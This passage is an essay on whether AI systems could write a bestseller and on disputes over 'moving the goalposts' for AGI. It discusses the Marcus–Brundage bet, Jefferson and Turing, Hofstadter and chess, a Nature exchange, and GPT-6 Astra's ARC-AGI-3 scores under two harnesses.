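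"Good enough" is vague, because the list measures sales rather than quality. *The Cuckoo's Calling* sold in large numbers only once readers knew that Robert Galbraith was J. K. Rowling. A respondent could have imagined a book as good as the weakest novel on the list, one as good as a typical novel on it, or one that would probably make the list without a famous author. The first would be much easier to write than the last.

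The wording makes the task easier in two other ways. It allows a short story, although the *New York Times* list consists of books, and AI does best in blind comparisons of short texts. It also sets no limit on human help, whereas several tasks that AI Impacts added later, in 2023, must be done "without more input from humans". Some respondents may have imagined an editor choosing the best of a thousand drafts.

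### Marcus and Brundage's bet

A bet between two people who disagree about AI has stricter terms. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024 and expects rapid progress. Gary Marcus, whose five-task test for AGI also included understanding a novel, is a well-known sceptic. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

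- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
- write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, without invented facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert;
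- write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction";
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The books, screenplays and discoveries must be made with "little or no human involvement". If AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus's estimate of Brundage's chance could be almost anything below that.

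A panel of judges that both men accept will decide, and may take months. As in the surveys, the question is what AI could do, so no publisher has to accept the book. The judges will consider whether each task is feasible at modest cost, for example with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, although some tailoring to each task is allowed.

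A million dollars would buy over 300,000 novels at the price Chakrabarty and colleagues found for fine-tuned models, about $3 per 100,000 words. But one person working for ten weeks, or about 400 hours, could read only 40 of them at ten hours each. The system would therefore have to write well fairly consistently or recognise its own best work. The judges would also have to decide whether a person who picked the winner from those 40 had only a "little" involvement.

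Pulitzer quality is a different standard from a place on a bestseller list. More than 300 novels a year reach the *New York Times* hardcover list, while the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction normally goes to one book, which a jury and a board choose without regard to sales. A system that wrote popular thrillers might pass the survey's test without meeting the Pulitzer standard. The task also requires non-fiction, where a single invented quotation could ruin a book.

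Marcus and Brundage agree that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that a system has the generality of AGI. One commenter objected that few people can write at Pulitzer level, so the books, screenplays and discoveries were "verging on 'super' intelligence". Matching Pulitzer winners is still within the human range, though almost no one could do eight of the tasks.

Brundage could also win without a Pulitzer-quality book. If AI managed the six easier tasks, it would need only two of the remaining four, such as the screenplays and proofs. The result will therefore not show whether AI can write such a book unless the judges publish a verdict on each task.

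The bet runs for about another year. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but that forecast is too old to be much use now. Recent successes in mathematics have probably improved Brundage's chances on proofs. The evidence on books has changed less, since the AI-written fiction that did well in blind tests was short.

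### Rules for judging a bestseller forecast

A forecasting question that required a book to actually make the list would avoid arguments about literary quality but have other problems. The table applies the survey's wording, the bet's book task and a simple "made the list" rule to four invented cases.

| Case | Good enough for the list (survey) | Pulitzer-quality books (bet) | Made the list |
|---|---|---|---|
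| Critics admire an AI system's novel and history book, but nobody publishes them | Probably | Yes, if the judges agree | No |
| A company secretly buys 5,000 copies of its system's dull novel | No | No | Yes, if the *Times* misses it |
| An AI-written thriller sells well, though critics find it formulaic | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person spends five months rewriting an AI draft, which then sells well | Unclear | No | Yes, unless the rule limits human help |

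A better rule would name the list, exclude bulk purchases and state how much of the final text the system must have written. It would also say what evidence counts, since neither a detector nor the drafts settled how much of Orélien's novel a machine wrote. If the rule required authors to release every prompt and draft, authors who hide their use of AI would not comply, so the answer might stay "no" for years after the first AI-written novel reached the list.

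## Whether the goalposts have been moved

Most claims about machine intelligence come without written rules for settling them, which makes it harder to see whether anyone later changes the standard. In 2026, people on both sides accused each other of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after a system has met it, without a reason that already applied beforehand. The accusation can be checked against dated records of what people said. These go back to 1949 and show a few real changes of standard, in both directions, but more often different people wanted different things from the start.

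### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

*The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949), a speech by a Manchester neurosurgeon, set an early standard that resembles writing a bestseller. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could produce a sonnet or a concerto from "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by arranging symbols at random, and also know that it had written the work.

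Jefferson never said that writing a sonnet would be enough. The machine also had to feel something, so someone who says today that a chatbot's poems don't count because it feels nothing is repeating his demand, not adding a new one. But nobody can tell whether a machine has met that demand. Jefferson said in the same speech that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, so he had ruled out any machine passing before anyone tried.

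Alan Turing answered Jefferson in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the Turing test. He pointed out that if feeling is the standard, the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same is true of other people, and we normally assume that they think. Turing suggested questioning the machine about poetry instead. In his imagined conversation, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought Jefferson would probably accept a machine that could keep answering like this.

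Jefferson seems not to have been persuaded. In a 1960 postscript, he called his paper "a protest against jumping to conclusions". He also recalled Turing saying that a machine might not write a sonnet Jefferson could understand, but would soon write one that another computer might enjoy.

Turing's standard was that a machine could pass for an ordinary person, which did not require it to write well. In another sample conversation, the examiner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the respondent declines, saying it never could write poetry. Most people would say much the same, so the refusal makes the respondent seem more human. Jefferson, by contrast, wanted a poet with feelings. The current disagreement about whether AGI has to write a bestseller or only hold a good conversation continues one that is more than 75 years old.

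### The AI effect and chess

The "AI effect" is the complaint that a task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979) that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics said it wasn't thinking.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he predicted that no program would beat every human at chess unless it had general intelligence. He wrote that such a program might refuse a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, though Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov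 might still be a deep thinker, but one could play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

Hofstadter had good grounds for dropping his published standard, although doing so when a machine was about to meet it looks like a clear case of moving the goalposts. His prediction linked championship chess to general intelligence. Deep Blue could play championship chess but could not talk about poetry or anything else, so it plainly lacked general intelligence. Hofstadter admitted that the link was wrong, since the alternative was to call Deep Blue generally intelligent.

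Suppose a critic originally thought that a program with general intelligence had a one in two chance of beating the champion, and that a program without it had a one in 1,000 chance. A win would then have multiplied the odds that the program had general intelligence by 500. Once narrow programs win routinely, a win hardly changes those odds. A fair critic can therefore change his mind about a test because a machine passed it, even though the timing looks suspicious, since the pass may be the first good evidence that the test was poor.

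The complaint about the AI effect is stronger when it concerns a series of such predictions. Someone who was wrong about chess, and then wrong about Go for the same reason, should be less sure that writing a good novel requires general intelligence. Hofstadter took this seriously in the case of music. In 1979 he wrote that a program would need emotions as complex as ours to compose anything beautiful. In the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope produced imitations of Chopin that fooled many trained musicians, and Hofstadter was shaken. He considered the possibility that music, or the human mind, was shallower than he had believed, rather than simply declaring the pieces bad.

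### The exchange in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They complain that critics retreat before each success and demand things of machines that they would never demand of a person. Erika Johnson, in an account of the article for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence that they consider:

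- conversation good enough for the Turing test, along with basic literacy;
- expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative work;
- superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two levels. They don't require the third for AGI, because very few people have reached it. Chen, the lead author, says the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence. Someone who expects an AGI to write a bestseller may be making the same mistake, since a bestseller takes much more than competent creative work.

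The evidence for the first level is a 2025 experiment in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. They therefore identified the machine correctly only 27% of the time. Turing had forecast in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. His forecast came true about 25 years later than he expected.

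In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus don't accept this as evidence of AGI. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot reported to have passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its mistakes, and convinced a third of the judges at an event in 2014. That was more than ten years before GPT-4.5, so critics didn't invent their doubts about brief conversations as a test afterwards as an excuse.

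Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in turn, argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that people have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or economically useful work. They say current systems fall short of the original standard because these systems lack persistent goals, struggle with long projects and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their errors.

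The older definitions only partly support this history. The economic version of AGI is as old as the term, since Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition concerned systems that could replace people in industrial and military operations. Legg and Hutter's 2007 formula, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, rewards success across many environments but has no cut-off. Both men have since helped write a definition that sets AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, close to Chen and colleagues' starting point. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition, which relies on tests in ten domains. GPT-5 scored only 57% on these tests, which supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' conclusion, but the definition fits poorly with their distrust of fixed sets of tasks.

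Several older definitions pose a different problem for Chen and colleagues because they require a system to learn. Gubrud's systems had to acquire general knowledge, and Morris and colleagues included learning new skills. GPT-5 scored zero in 2025 on storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year, in a passage quoted by a reader of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article by the philosophy site Daily Nous. That is a fair answer to the complaint that language models learn slowly, but it doesn't address systems that forget what they learned when the session ends.

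Chen and colleagues are right that many critics ask for more than the early definitions of AGI did. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are also right that AGI never meant only passing a set of tests. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to the term's original meaning, because the people who coined and popularised it did not specify how good a system had to be.

Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. If human tasks define AGI, it is odd to call an appeal to a human task biased. Chen and colleagues could reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence, and that the word "almost" allows some exceptions. Still, they seem to relax the definition where current systems fail it.

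The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can never be enough to establish intelligence, because a giant table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test without being intelligent. For 100-word conversations using a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the table would need 10³⁰⁰ entries, while the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it and says his point is conceptual. He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But because the table couldn't exist, it is much weaker evidence against a practical test than real systems like Deep Blue or Eugene Goostman.

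### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

Seven months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the September 3 press briefing with those words. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter and wrote that "AGI has arrived".

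Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally make the claim in its launch materials. OpenAI's charter still defines AGI by economically valuable work, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of such work across 44 occupations. Claiming AGI also had fewer financial consequences than before. Until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft, but under the amended deal those payments run through 2030 regardless.

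Brockman offered a personal judgement, not a lower standard to replace the charter's. Because he gave no standard, nobody could check his judgement, so people argued about evidence from a benchmark that another organisation had built.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, makes puzzles that ordinary people can solve and AI systems find hard. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its third set, which consists of simple games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. A model has to work them out by trying things, and it scores more if it needs fewer actions. For each level it completes, the score is

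$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says that humans score 100%, but this doesn't mean every human would. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level. AI systems are therefore compared with people who succeeded at the game, who are probably better at it than the average person.

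The table shows how quickly models have caught up with each set. The figures for the first two rows' last column are OpenAI's own.

| Version | Introduced | Task | Early result | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several steps of reasoning | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 95.0% |
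| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% (best model at release) | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Astra has two scores on the third set because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it controls things like what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions. The second run cost about $7,000 less.

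Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its best score without the adapter.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with the new model's 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

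The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. The benchmark's paper stated that official scores would use no harness, because a future AGI should not need help designed for a particular task. On July 29, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for retaining the reasoning and condensing the history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up to keep comparisons fair. In September, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

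That is a change in how ARC Prize reports results, but a defensible one. OpenAI says the settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If so, they aren't the kind of help the paper objected to. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, but TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call. People playing the games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapter score seems the better measure of whether Astra, with its normal memory, can learn these games. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies.

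ARC Prize accepted that Astra had surpassed human efficiency with the adapter, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also admitted that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The launch announcement of March 25 contains no such warning, so ARC Prize must have given it elsewhere. Even without that warning, the paper is good evidence that ARC Prize held this position before it saw Astra's score. The paper describes the gap between current AI and AGI as "definitionally a moving target" that will need new tests. It also defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize has changed its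 tests, but it used the same definition in September.

Independent testing also supports the refusal. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. Astra's large gain at learning grid games did not come with a similar gain across other work.

ARC Prize risks making new tests forever without ever accepting that AGI has arrived. François Chollet, who designed the benchmarks, set a stopping point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales applied a similar standard in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, where he was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Both standards are fair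 to machines because nearly every adult would meet them.

ARC Prize's next benchmark may be harder to defend. The organization is considering how to test "open-ended innovation", but most people never produce an important innovation. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks, the tasks won't fit Chollet's rule.

### Higher demands on AGI and looser uses of superintelligence

Some critics have already raised the standard for AGI to rare human achievements. None of the five tasks Gary Marcus proposed in 2022 required prize-winning work, but the ten he agreed on with Miles Brundage in December 2024 include books, screenplays and discoveries of prize-winning quality. A system that understood films and novels and could formalise proofs would be an AGI by the first list but far from passing the second.

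Marcus did not clearly move the goalposts there, because in 2024 nobody had shown a system that met the first standard, and Brundage accepted the second. But it matters which list Marcus uses now. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that after Astra's launch Marcus shared a ten-point definition, said Astra met only one or two of the points, and concluded that it fell short "by conventional definitions". A definition that includes prize-winning work is hardly conventional, and almost no human would meet it.

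Governments have helped to blur the line between AGI and superintelligence. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It described AGI as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which most researchers would call superintelligence. The Marine Corps University article treats the two terms as synonyms. *Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, suggests that marketing contributed to the confusion. Companies began to call all sorts of machine learning "AI", so people needed "AGI" for something grander, and that term picked up associations with superintelligence and the robots of science fiction.

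Others have lowered the standard for AGI. Forrester, a consultancy, says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that the first of its four stages of AGI is now happening. It had forecast this stage, "competent AGI", for 2026 to 2030 and defined it as working effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester published this standard in advance, but a system confined to one domain lacks the generality that the term AGI requires.

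Companies have also begun to use "superintelligence" for things that are nearer or narrower than Bostrom's meaning:

- Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter of July 2025, promised Meta's users a "personal superintelligence" that would help them pursue their goals and be better friends.
- Microsoft, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (June 2025), described a system that diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%.
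- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2026 that people at his company talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", according to Information Age. In the same interview he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Some of these uses are looser than others. Bostrom allows for superintelligence in a single domain, so "medical superintelligence" has a precedent as long as the word "medical" is kept. The evidence for Microsoft's system was weaker than the name suggests, because the doctors it was compared with had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines. Altman's phrase is harder to define. If superintelligence is a gradual process that is already under way, no particular achievement marks its beginning, and nobody can show that a company has failed to reach it.

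The same habit could easily spread to books. A company whose system wrote one successful thriller might advertise the system as a "literary superintelligence", although it would have to write far better than every living novelist to meet Bostrom's domain-specific definition.

### Four tests, applied to an AI bestseller

Suppose that a critic has said for years that machines will never write a bestseller. An AI-written novel then reaches the *New York Times* list, and the critic replies that it doesn't count because the machine didn't write it unaided, or hasn't done so repeatedly, or because the book has no literary merit. Four questions help to tell whether the new condition is fair:

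1. Did anyone state the condition in advance?
2. Is the same person changing the standard?
3. Has anything met the old standard without having the ability it stood for?
4. Would the critic apply the new condition to humans?

None of these questions is decisive alone. Hofstadter does badly on the first two in the case of chess but very well on the third, and his revision was right. The second question mainly prevents the common error of treating "the critics" as one person. If one critic asked for a bestseller in 2025 and a different critic asks for a masterpiece in 2028, neither has moved the goalposts. Showing that someone has moved them requires two statements by the same person, or a later statement by someone who had accepted the earlier standard.

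In this case the critic is the same person throughout, so the table covers the other three questions.

| Added condition | Stated in advance? | Can a book reach the list without the ability? | Would it be fair to humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unaided" | In Marcus and Brundage's bet, nearly; in the surveys of AI researchers, no | Yes, if people did much of the writing | No, if it rules out ordinary editing |
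| "Repeatedly" | Not in the bet or the surveys | Yes, through luck, bulk buying or a famous name | Only if it takes account of the number of attempts |
| "Of literary merit" | In the bet, through "Pulitzer-caliber" | Yes, if the ability is writing literature | Not as a condition for general intelligence |

"Unaided" is a reasonable requirement if it means that the machine has to write the book, rather than its owner or an editor, since the claim was about what a machine could do. But human novelists get help from agents, editors and friends who read early drafts, so a critic who rejects the book because a copy-editor corrected it is holding the machine to a stricter standard than publishers apply to people. A fair requirement would allow the machine as much help as a first-time novelist normally gets. A similar problem arises with Astra's memory, where a fair comparison depends on which aids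 people have when they do the task.

The critic has a good reason to say "repeatedly", since one success may be luck. That was true before any machine succeeded, even if the critic had never mentioned it. But a weak system can also succeed repeatedly if it makes enough attempts, so the critic should ask for a success rate. People accept that a human author can write after one bestseller. Margaret Mitchell published only one novel in her lifetime, *Gone with the Wind*, but readers can see that she did not publish 100,000 others that failed.

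Whether it is fair to add "of literary merit" to the test depends on what the critic had been claiming. If the critic always said that machines could not write *well*, and mentioned bestsellers only as an example, they can reasonably point out that plenty of bad books sell. But if they chose sales to avoid arguments about taste, the added condition tests a different ability. In either case, failing to meet it can support the conclusion that the machine is not a great writer, but not that it lacks general intelligence. Many bestselling authors have general intelligence but have never written anything that literary critics admire.

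The critic should also say who will judge the book's merit, and have them read it without knowing who wrote it. Otherwise the author's identity alone could decide the result, since readers in several experiments rated the same story lower when they believed a machine had written it. If the judges admire the book and the critic then objects that real literature requires suffering, that is Jefferson's condition, and the critic should have stated it at the start.

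Enthusiasts can also move the goalposts by lowering the standard after setting it. Someone might predict that a superintelligent machine will write a book that reaches the *New York Times* bestseller list, then announce that superintelligence has arrived when an AI-assisted book spends a day at the top of a small Amazon category. They would also have to explain why the same result doesn't make a human author superintelligent.
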